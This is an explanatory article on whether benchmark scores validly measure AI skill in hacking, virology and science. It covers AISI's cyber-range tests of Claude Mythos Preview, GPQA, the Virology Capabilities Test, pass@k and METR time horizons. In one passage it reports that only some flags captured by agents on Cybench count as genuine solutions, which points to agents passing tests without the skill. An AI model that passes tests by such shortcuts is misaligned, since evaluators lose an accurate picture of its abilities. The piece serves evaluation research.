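# Measuring AI performance in specialised technical domains, and whether the measurements are valid

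## What does a benchmark score claim, and what would make the claim valid?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers use to compare AI systems. For years most benchmarks posed short questions that any educated adult could check. Many now cover work that takes people years to learn, such as finding security holes in software, working out why a virology experiment failed, repairing a large program or diagnosing a patient. It matters whether a high score means what people take it to mean, because AI companies consult the scores when they decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it, and regulators have begun to use them too.

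Benchmarks of technical work often test an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions and stops it when it reaches a limit. Strictly, a score applies to a model in a particular harness, although people tend to leave out the harness when they quote the score.

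Cybench is a typical hacking benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes the full set as 39 challenges from four competitions, in areas such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). In these capture-the-flag tasks, the organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, in the target, and an agent submits the flag to show that it has broken in.

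### What people infer from a score

Suppose a newspaper reports that a model scored 70% on a hacking benchmark. Readers might come away believing any of the following:

1. The model passed 70% of the tasks in this benchmark.
2. It would pass about 70% of similar tasks.
3. It has hacking skill.
4. It could attack a real company.

The claim that the model passed 70% of these tasks is little more than a record of the test result. It is valid if the marking was right and the testers described their set-up accurately.

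Saying that a model would pass 70% of *similar* tasks is already a forecast. *New Report*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Say a model passes 27 of Cybench's 39 challenges, or 69%. If those 39 were a random draw from a large pool of such challenges, the usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 84% for the model's pass rate on the whole pool. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST points out. Even this interval assumes too much, since the challenges come from contests for human players and not from any inventory of what hackers do.

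Hacking skill is different because nobody can observe it directly. Testing theory calls an unobserved attribute like this a construct, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities that people ascribe to AI. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. That inference can fail in both directions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it), and a model in a poor harness may have a capability without showing it. A model may also pass without the skill. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), a score supports a claim about a capability only if success on the test requires that capability. This condition can fail on Cybench, where *How Do LLM Agents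 Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) classes only 62% of the flags that agents recovered as genuine solutions (the median over six models).

The leap to a real company is the longest, and a real case closely resembles the imaginary newspaper's. After the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a suite of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. The model succeeded 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI noted that even expert tasks of this type test specific skills in isolation, and it added a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which an agent can safely attempt a long attack. The model completed all 32 steps of that attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah,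 2026) reported that a newer version had done so in 6 of 10. But the range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded in April that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access to the network, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns about roughly this pattern: even good evidence that a model has a capability does not show that a benchmark result will hold in practice. That step needs separate evidence.

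### Kinds of validity evidence

Psychologists faced this problem decades before anyone tested a language model. They wanted to measure traits such as anxiety and intelligence, which they couldn't observe directly, and they had only questionnaires and puzzles. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the distinctions that AI researchers now borrow.

To establish **content validity**, a tester defines the universe of relevant items and shows that the test samples it systematically. For hacking, that universe would include scouting a network, moving between machines and avoiding detection, all of which are missing from a benchmark made only of cryptography and web puzzles. The mix of tasks matters because agents are better at some than others. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) reports that they do better on small generative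 tasks than on large analytic ones, and calls for benchmarks with finer categories of attack and defence and with large real projects. A benchmark can also be too broad. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines attack, defence, knowledge questions and the handling of private data into a single overall score, but it is not obvious that keeping personal data safe and breaking into a server belong to one construct.

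**Criterion validity** is how well test scores agree with an outcome outside the test that people care about. Cronbach and Meehl call it predictive if the outcome comes later and concurrent if testers record it at about the same time as the test. The test can be artificial. They note that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. In cybersecurity, researchers might run twenty models through a benchmark and then count how many previously unknown flaws each one finds in real software over the next six months. AISI plans to track how AI-assisted flaw-finding and trial break-ins perform on real systems, which could supply such data.

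Often there is no outcome that everyone would accept as the standard, and Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validity for this situation. Their worked example is an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support a prediction about sweating, but not the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. So the researcher checks other relations that should hold if the test measures anxiety. Scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The whole pattern lends support to the claim. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the web of expected relations between a construct and things people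 can observe.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into a procedure. They argue that any test mixes the trait of interest with the method of measuring it, and that a researcher needs at least two traits and two methods to separate them. **Convergent** evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. A test has **discriminant** evidence if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of something else. In a 1936 study they describe, a test of "social intelligence" lacked discriminant evidence. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, on the whole less than they correlated with parts of a test of mental alertness.

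Researchers could apply the same procedure to a hacking benchmark, using capture-the-flag tasks as one method and expert-graded written security audits as another. If the models that capture the most flags also write the best audits, that is convergent evidence. Researchers could then add a test of ordinary programming. If the flag scores correlate with programming scores as closely as they do with audit scores, the discriminant evidence is missing, and the flag scores may reflect ordinary programming ability rather than a distinct hacking skill.

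### Reliability is not validity

The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines reliability as the consistency of measurements when testers repeat the procedure. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, where reliability is agreement between two measurements of a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods as different as possible. If an agent scores 69%, 70% and 71% on the same challenges in three successive weeks, its scores are reliable, but they may still measure something other than hacking ability.

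The same applies to graders. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, observes that graders can agree with one another and still all be scoring a distorted signal. Agreement is still worth checking, and Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on testing agents did not report agreement corrected for chance. However, Caban picked the papers to illustrate known problems, so that share does not estimate how common the omission is across the field.

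With agents, "reliability" has a second meaning: how consistently the agent succeeds at a task. An average score doesn't show this. A model that solves 70% of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest gets the same average as one with a 70% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds, and averaging the results. The consistent model gets 1 and the erratic one gets 0.16. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which they measure more broadly, including things like how well an agent copes with reworded instructions. Which of the two models is more worrying depends on the use. A 30% chance of failure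 on each task may not matter to an attacker who can keep retrying, but it would matter to a hospital.

### One judgement about the meaning of a score

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that one kind of validity cannot substitute for another. All of them are evidence for a single judgement about what the scores mean, not about the test itself. On this view, whether Cybench is valid depends on what its scores are used as evidence of. The same 70% score may be sound evidence about one set of puzzles but weak evidence about the safety of a bank.

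Messick lists six aspects of the judgement:

- **Content:** whether the tasks are relevant and cover the construct.
- **Substantive:** whether test-takers really use the mental processes that the theory assumes.
- **Structural:** whether the scoring fits the structure of the skill.
- **Generalizability:** whether the meaning of the score holds across tasks, settings and groups.
- **External:** whether scores relate as expected to other measures and to outcomes.
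- **Consequential:** what follows from using the scores.

Some measurement specialists thought, as Messick acknowledges, that including consequences overburdened the concept of validity. His account of how validity fails has been less controversial, and it applies to AI almost unchanged. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as the puzzles with no defenders do, or something irrelevant can affect the scores. For example, a fussy answer format makes a hacking task harder for reasons unrelated to hacking, while a published solution in the model's training data makes it easier. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a problem similar to the published solution, coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's test-taking but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

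### Why expert domains are harder

Specialised questions are harder to check than simple arithmetic because only an expert can check them. A question about a failed cell culture needs a virologist, and a careful tester would want a second virologist to check the first. Experts' ratings of how difficult their own questions are are not a safe guide either. When NIST analysed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. NIST leaves open whether people and models have difficulty with different things or the labels are wrong for people too.

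Some answers are also dangerous, and a responsible tester may not want to publish a full, correct answer to a question about enhancing a pathogen, or a working attack on widely used software. There are other reasons to keep a test private. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on datasets it withholds from developers, with outside experts contributing material. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* says the data is withheld to keep it out of training. Whatever the reason, secrecy means that fewer outsiders can spot a bad question or a wrong answer.

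Outcomes that would show whether a score is valid are also scarce. Successful attackers rarely publish their methods, victims have reasons to keep quiet, and nobody can correlate benchmark scores with biological catastrophes that have not happened. In a neighbouring field, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves criterion validity out of its assessment because no accepted standard exists to compare the tests with. For such cases, Messick advises relying more on the other evidence and making a compelling argument that it suffices. That is reasonable, but it leaves room for wishful thinking, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that "rationalization is not construct validation."

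Even convergent evidence is hard to get in cybersecurity. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the main hacking benchmarks are not directly comparable because they differ in their tasks, harnesses and definitions of success. If two of them rank the same models differently, any of these differences could be the cause.

### How often do benchmark makers supply the evidence?

Official guidance is still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from early 2026, says that consistent practices for valid AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of what researchers do in practice.

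The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out papers that did not introduce a relevant benchmark, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. They then answered a fixed list of questions about what each paper set out to measure, how it chose and scored the tasks, and what its authors concluded.

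Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. In 12.3% of the papers, all the tasks came from convenience sampling, meaning the use of whatever data is readily available, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. That can skew a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's results on those questions would not predict how it copes with large numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

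Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the phenomenon, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else, for instance by checking separately whether models can follow the answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of possible tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination (models having seen the questions in training), for instance by holding some tasks back.
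6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for want of the skill in question.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity, from the definition through to the final claim.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge the benchmark generally valid for measuring school mathematics. They are less comfortable when people take the result as evidence of "logical reasoning", which is much like inferring hacking skill from captured flags.

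One fundamental limit of the review is that the reviewers judged the papers but did not check the scores by re-marking answers or rerunning models. A paper can rank models correctly without reporting any statistical tests, or have errors in its answer key despite following all eight recommendations.

Some of the percentages are also less reliable than they look. Bean and colleagues, to their credit, report how often two reviewers agreed when they independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. On the yes-or-no question of whether a paper defined its phenomenon, the reviewers agreed 53.7% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 50%. That is 0.073 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on how a paper sampled its tasks was 0.122. Agreement was much better on plainer matters, such as whether the paper compared models with people (0.610), and averaged 0.524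 over all 30 questions. The 78.2% and the convenience-sampling figures are therefore best read as rough impressions.

Finally, Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of leading academic conferences misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review or that appear in specialist venues. Many tests of dangerous expertise come from these sources. The review could not have covered the suite behind AISI's 73%, for example.

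## How is a test of expert skill built?

Most of the weaknesses that Bean and colleagues looked for enter a test while people are building it. The builders define the skill, write or collect tasks, settle the correct answers and ask independent experts to check them. They often throw out anything a non-expert could look up. Then they give the same tasks to people, for comparison with the models, and decide how much to publish. Builders go back and forth between these steps, because they may not discover that they defined the skill badly until they try out the questions.

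### Defining the skill and fixing the answer

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe what AISI had learned by September 2024 from writing hundreds of questions. Ideally, AISI starts from a risk model, which describes who might do harm and what abilities they would need. The risk model determines what kind of user each question should imitate. A layperson's question might contain a common misconception, while a trained scientist's might combine two fields. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that questions often resemble an exam too much and a real user's questions too little. They also acknowledge that, in practice, AISI developed its risk models and questions together, and used early results to see where the risk models needed more detail.

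AISI mostly uses open-ended questions, since a model can answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong options. Open-ended questions make the marking guide harder to write. If the guide requires any two of five points, the question has to ask for two. If a question asks only for the prime minister's name but the guide also mentions the election date, an automated grader may mark a correct name as incomplete. To catch such mismatches, AISI has people or AI systems answer the draft questions, then revises the questions and guides together, and does this two or three times. Trouble grading the answers suggests that the guide needs work. AISI also prefers guides that define a partly correct answer, so that testers can see when a model is getting close.

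### Where the tasks come from

Experts, like the ones AISI used, can write questions that target exactly the skill the test's builders want to measure, including knowledge that nobody has written down. But they are slow and expensive, and tend to write short, self-contained questions because long tasks cost much more to write and check.

Records of past work supply problems that somebody had to solve. Open-source software projects keep bug reports alongside the changes that fixed them, and SWE-bench, a widely used software-repair benchmark, is built from such pairs. In security, benchmark builders use vulnerability databases. They restore the flawed version of a program and test whether an agent can find or exploit the flaw. These records come with a known answer, and often with an automatic way to check a new one. However, a model may have been trained on these records. Records are also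 selective. A vulnerability database lists only the flaws that people found and reported, so a benchmark drawn from it will have too few of the kinds that people tend to miss.

Some builders alter the records. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes ProtocolQA, a set of 82 multiple-choice questions about published laboratory protocols in which the builders changed or removed a step. The model reads about the outcome and works out which step to correct. The protocols are real, but question writers invented the mistakes, and people working in a laboratory may make different ones.

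The remaining option is to build an environment from scratch. AISI started with public capture-the-flag challenges, but Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that they were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI's own cyber ranges have a mix of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. Nobody has published a solution to a new range, and the designers can place flags along the route to record how far an agent gets. But there are very few ranges. AISI had two when it reported in May 2026 that a model had completed both, so the result depends heavily on how the designers happened to lay out those two networks.

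### GPQA

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues published in 2023. "Google-proof" means that searching the web is not enough to find the answer. In one example question, a chemist complains that two compounds are "on top of each other". The correct answer is that the compounds have similar polarities. Chemists use polarity to separate compounds, and someone who had done this work would understand at once that these two had ended up in nearly the same place.

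Rein and colleagues had an expert write each question. A second expert in the field answered it and commented, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried it, with free use of the web. Writers earned bonuses when the experts got a question right and when the non-experts got it wrong. Together, these bonuses gave writers little reason to submit a question that was difficult only because it was muddled, since the experts would get it wrong too.

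Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and non-experts 34%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. LabIndex, an unsigned index of benchmarks, puts the experts at 74% after discounting clear mistakes found afterwards.

Most scores that people quote today are for a subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a question qualified if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did. This makes the human scores on Diamond hard to use, since the builders picked the questions by how those same people had done. The non-experts couldn't have averaged more than one in three, however good they were. People also mix up the two sets. Artificial Analysis gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on Diamond, but that figure belongs to the larger set, and LabIndex gives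 81.3% for Diamond. (A strict reading of the selection rule would imply 100%, so there were presumably exceptions.)

Models have passed all of these figures. In Vals AI's results, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored 30.6% on Diamond, and by September 2026 the leading model had scored 95.5%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, treats GPQA as the prime example of an outdated kind of test, with text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that an expert can do in several hours. Epoch AI suggests that test builders give up at least one of these features, for example by using images or by setting problems that no human has solved.

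### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure troubleshooting skill. Each question describes a laboratory scenario and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and about two thirds of the questions include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists pick up much of this knowledge in lab meetings and hallway conversations, and it is hard to find in textbooks. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

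Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and the average was nearly six years. SecureBio recruited some of them at a virology conference because it had found such a project hard to explain in a cold email. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, without writers and reviewers knowing each other's identities. SecureBio also dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322 in the test.

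Removing questions that people can look up keeps the test from measuring search skills, but it also leaves out a kind of problem that is common in real laboratory work. The remaining questions sample only the hard part of the job, so a score of 50% on VCT doesn't mean that a model could help with half of a virologist's problems.

SecureBio then asked virologists to declare their areas of expertise and gave each one a matching set of questions, so that nobody lost marks over a technique they had never used. The virologists still averaged only 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. For a fairer comparison, SecureBio also scored o3 on each virologist's own set, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

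The marking is probably part of the reason experts did so badly on questions that other experts had written and checked. Each question in this format has between four and ten statements, and a respondent earns the mark only by selecting every correct statement and no others. Someone who judges any single statement correctly 80% of the time would earn the mark on a six-statement question only about 26% of the time, if the judgements are independent.

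Each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, which individual virologists were surprisingly bad at identifying. SecureBio's alternative explanation is that models do better because they have learned from the writings of the whole field. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether this is right or whether some of the official answers are wrong or debatable. SecureBio mentions a few cases in which AI systems consistently disagreed with the answer key.

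Models have improved since then. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored 52.0%, above every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for a model that came out that June. In July, SecureBio issued a revised test of 279 questions, whose scores are not directly comparable with the older ones. On the 107 questions that need no image, experts scored 21.1%, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. The same report gives 56.4% for GLM-5.2, the best of 13 open models, which means it still failed to get full marks on more than 40% of those questions.

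### What does it mean to beat the experts?

A test of expert skill depends on who the experts were and what the testers let them do. People with one year of graduate research could write questions for VCT. For its own chemistry and biology questions, AISI used people with PhDs or equivalent professionals, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four or more years in biosecurity *policy* as an example of an equivalent. Someone with that background may know a lot about biological risk but have done little laboratory work. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan machine-learning experiments, had stricter requirements. Its 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

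An expert baseline depends on the experts' time and tools as much as on their credentials. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the experts behind the VCT baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The ban on colleagues makes sense because the aim was to measure individuals, but SecureBio itself says that virologists who are stuck usually ask several colleagues. The 22.1% therefore describes virologists working alone under a time limit, and a laboratory that discussed the problem might do much better. *TasteVal*, by contrast, paid its experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before they began, then gave them the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the models.

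Participants also have to want to do well. AISI tried paying a base rate per answer plus a bonus for each correct one. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when a question looked too hard, some people typed a short wrong answer, collected the base rate and moved on. For large experiments, AISI now asks its own staff how they would game a payment scheme before using it. Zhang and colleagues, who measured how much AI helps novices with biology tasks, mostly paid participants by the hour for the written tasks, with no bonus. This gave participants little financial incentive to try hard, but the researchers argue that it also gave them little incentive to cheat.

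Samples of experts are often small, and SecureBio's experts often answer only part of a test. On World-Class Biology, another of its tests, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. That one result is almost no evidence of how skilled the model or the expert is. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

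Even with good data, whether a model outperforms experts can depend on how the expert scores are summarised. SecureBio reports the average expert score on VCT. *TasteVal* has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the better attempt as its baseline, which is harder to beat. If two experts each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, at least one of them will solve it 75% of the time. A model that solved 60% of such problems would score above the average expert but below the better of two.

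Relative scores are easy to misread too. AISI reported that the best models were almost 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The experts scored 44%, so the models scored a little over 80%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks AI developers to report their experts' fields, how they recruited them, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. AISI advises settling the details of the baseline before reporting, with the people who will use the result, because otherwise a model may beat the experts without anyone knowing whether to be concerned.

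### Difficulty tiers

Testers can grade tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them, rather than compare total scores. In May 2024, AISI (2024) graded hacking tasks by school level and reported that models could solve simple capture-the-flag challenges of the kind set for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Its later scale has four levels. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten. In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025, the best models succeeded on 50%, and AISI had seen a model complete an expert-level task for the first time. Months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

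The tiers are easy for officials to understand, which is an advantage, but they describe human skill. A person who can do a ten-year task can usually do the one-year tasks too, and has developed a lot of judgement along the way. A model that can do a ten-year task may fail the one-year tasks or lack that judgement. NIST found that difficulty labels were a poor guide for models, which is a reason for caution, although its finding concerned science questions rather than hacking.

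AISI also estimates how long an expert would need for each of its narrower hacking tasks, which gives a finer scale than four levels. It calls such measures inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, while it easily completes others that people find hard. The times are experts' estimates, so misjudging how hard a task is for people distorts the model's result.

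### Publish the questions or keep them private?

The builders of a test also have to decide who may see it. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that AISI would keep its methods private to prevent manipulation. Published questions can spoil a test for models by turning up in their training data, and they can spoil it for people too. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one benchmark and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other.

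A score is harder to interpret when details of the test are secret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. According to the report, benchmarks were the only evaluations whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because example questions are usually available. For the other kinds, readers had too little information to tell what a given performance meant.

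Many builders compromise between publishing their tests and keeping them private. In 2024 AISI ran both public and private capture-the-flag challenges, and models did about as well on the private ones, which suggested that leaked solutions were not inflating the public scores. SecureBio published a paper on VCT but keeps World-Class Biology and two related tests private, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). SecureBio also licenses its evaluations to several leading AI companies. Licensing lets the companies that make release decisions use the tests, but it presumably gives them more access than NIST's programme of withheld tests does.

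A benchmark can also stay public if its makers keep replacing the questions. According to Artificial Analysis, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench continuously collects new problems from coding competitions. This works because the competitions keep producing problems with checkable answers. Virology has no similar source of questions, and SecureBio needed 68 experts to produce a single set.

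## How are results turned into a number?

Testers have more freedom in how they summarise an agent's passes and failures than readers tend to realise. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI could fairly call that a 30% success rate. From the same ten attempts, it could also report a 92% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, or a 7% chance that two attempts both succeed.

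### Passes, steps and points

The simplest number is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly or, for an agent, the share of attempts that pass. Partial success gets no credit. That suits a capture-the-flag task, where the agent either gets the flag or doesn't, but it loses a lot of information about a long attack, because an agent that fails at the last of 32 steps gets the same zero as one that fails at the first.

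AISI therefore also counts the steps an agent completes. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the two best models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, averaged around 22 of the 32 steps (about 69%) with a budget of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3. Partial credit is most useful for weaker models, which would otherwise all score zero.

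But a step count gives every step equal weight, even though one may be far harder than another. The steps also come in order, so a model that gets stuck on one may never be tested on the later ones. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 failed it because it got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that come first, so its score is very weak evidence about whether it could have attacked the control system.

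For written answers, testers often use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Rubrics reward coverage, so a plan for a cell culture could earn nine points out of ten and still be useless because the missing point was sterilising the equipment. Testers can make such points compulsory, but that makes the marking partly all-or-nothing again. On the Virology Capabilities Test's six-statement questions, which give credit only if every statement is judged correctly, someone who judges 80% of statements correctly would score about 26%. If the test gave credit for each statement, they would score 80%. If a model does the marking, its mistakes add more uncertainty. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a statistical framework for assessing the grader while also answering the main research question.

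### Repeated attempts

The 92% figure is an example of pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent has attempted a task *n* times and succeeded *c* times, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success. Mythos Preview had 3 successes and 7 failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 252 possible groups of five among the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

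If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from them are all successes is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With 3 successes in 10 attempts and *k* = 2, 3 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two successes, so the chance is about 7%.

An attacker who can retry unseen cares about pass@k, with *k* as large as they can afford. If the first failure would set off an alarm and lock them out, they get a single try and pass@1 is the figure that matters. A defender who relies on a model to, say, check every incoming file needs it to work each time, so the all-*k* figure is the relevant one. (A defender who wants to know how dangerous *other people's* models are should look at the attacker's pass@k, unless the defender's monitoring is good enough to hold attackers to one try.)

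Ten attempts are too few to make any of these estimates precise. If the model's true chance of success were exactly 30%, five fresh attempts would include at least one success 83% of the time, not the 92% the formula gives. The formula is right on average over many sets of ten attempts, but it can be well off for any one set. The true chance may also be far from 30%. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, its 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%, which would put pass@5 anywhere from 29% to over 99%.

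To score a whole benchmark, testers need to compute pass@k for each task and then average the results. Suppose a model averages 30% on single attempts. If it has a 30% chance on every task, five attempts raise its score to 83%. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, five attempts leave it at 30%. Real models seem to be somewhere in between, so retrying helps, but less than the average success rate alone would suggest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined sets of repeated attempts by 26 AI systems at software tasks. A standard statistical model that treats the attempts as independent predicts that about 60% of the sets would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

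Retrying only helps someone who can recognise a success. This is easy in capture-the-flag exercises, where the captured flag shows that an attempt worked. A 2026 note on metrics from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, quotes earlier research which found that, without an automatic check, the usual ways of picking one answer from many stopped improving after several hundred samples.

Percentages can also mislead when success is nearly certain. METR's note describes counting "nines" of reliability with the formula −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a percentage point but leaves the defender checking files with a tenth as many failures to clean up.

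**Cost per success** is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $100 and succeeds 30% of the time, a success costs $333 on average. A weaker model that costs $20 an attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs only $200 per success, so a patient attacker might prefer it. The calculation assumes independent retries, and the cost is infinite for a task that the model never solves. That limits its use for tracking progress because, as METR points out in its note, new models often reach scores that were almost impossible for older ones at any price.

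### METR's time horizon

METR is best known for expressing results in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates time horizons.

First, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Of the 228 tasks in the version that Nguyen and Fithian studied, 29% had no usable measured time, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

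The agent then makes about six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task and *p* is the agent's predicted chance of success. The fit produces two numbers for each model, *h* and β, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

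A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The figures in the post imply a β of roughly 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon about 70 minutes.

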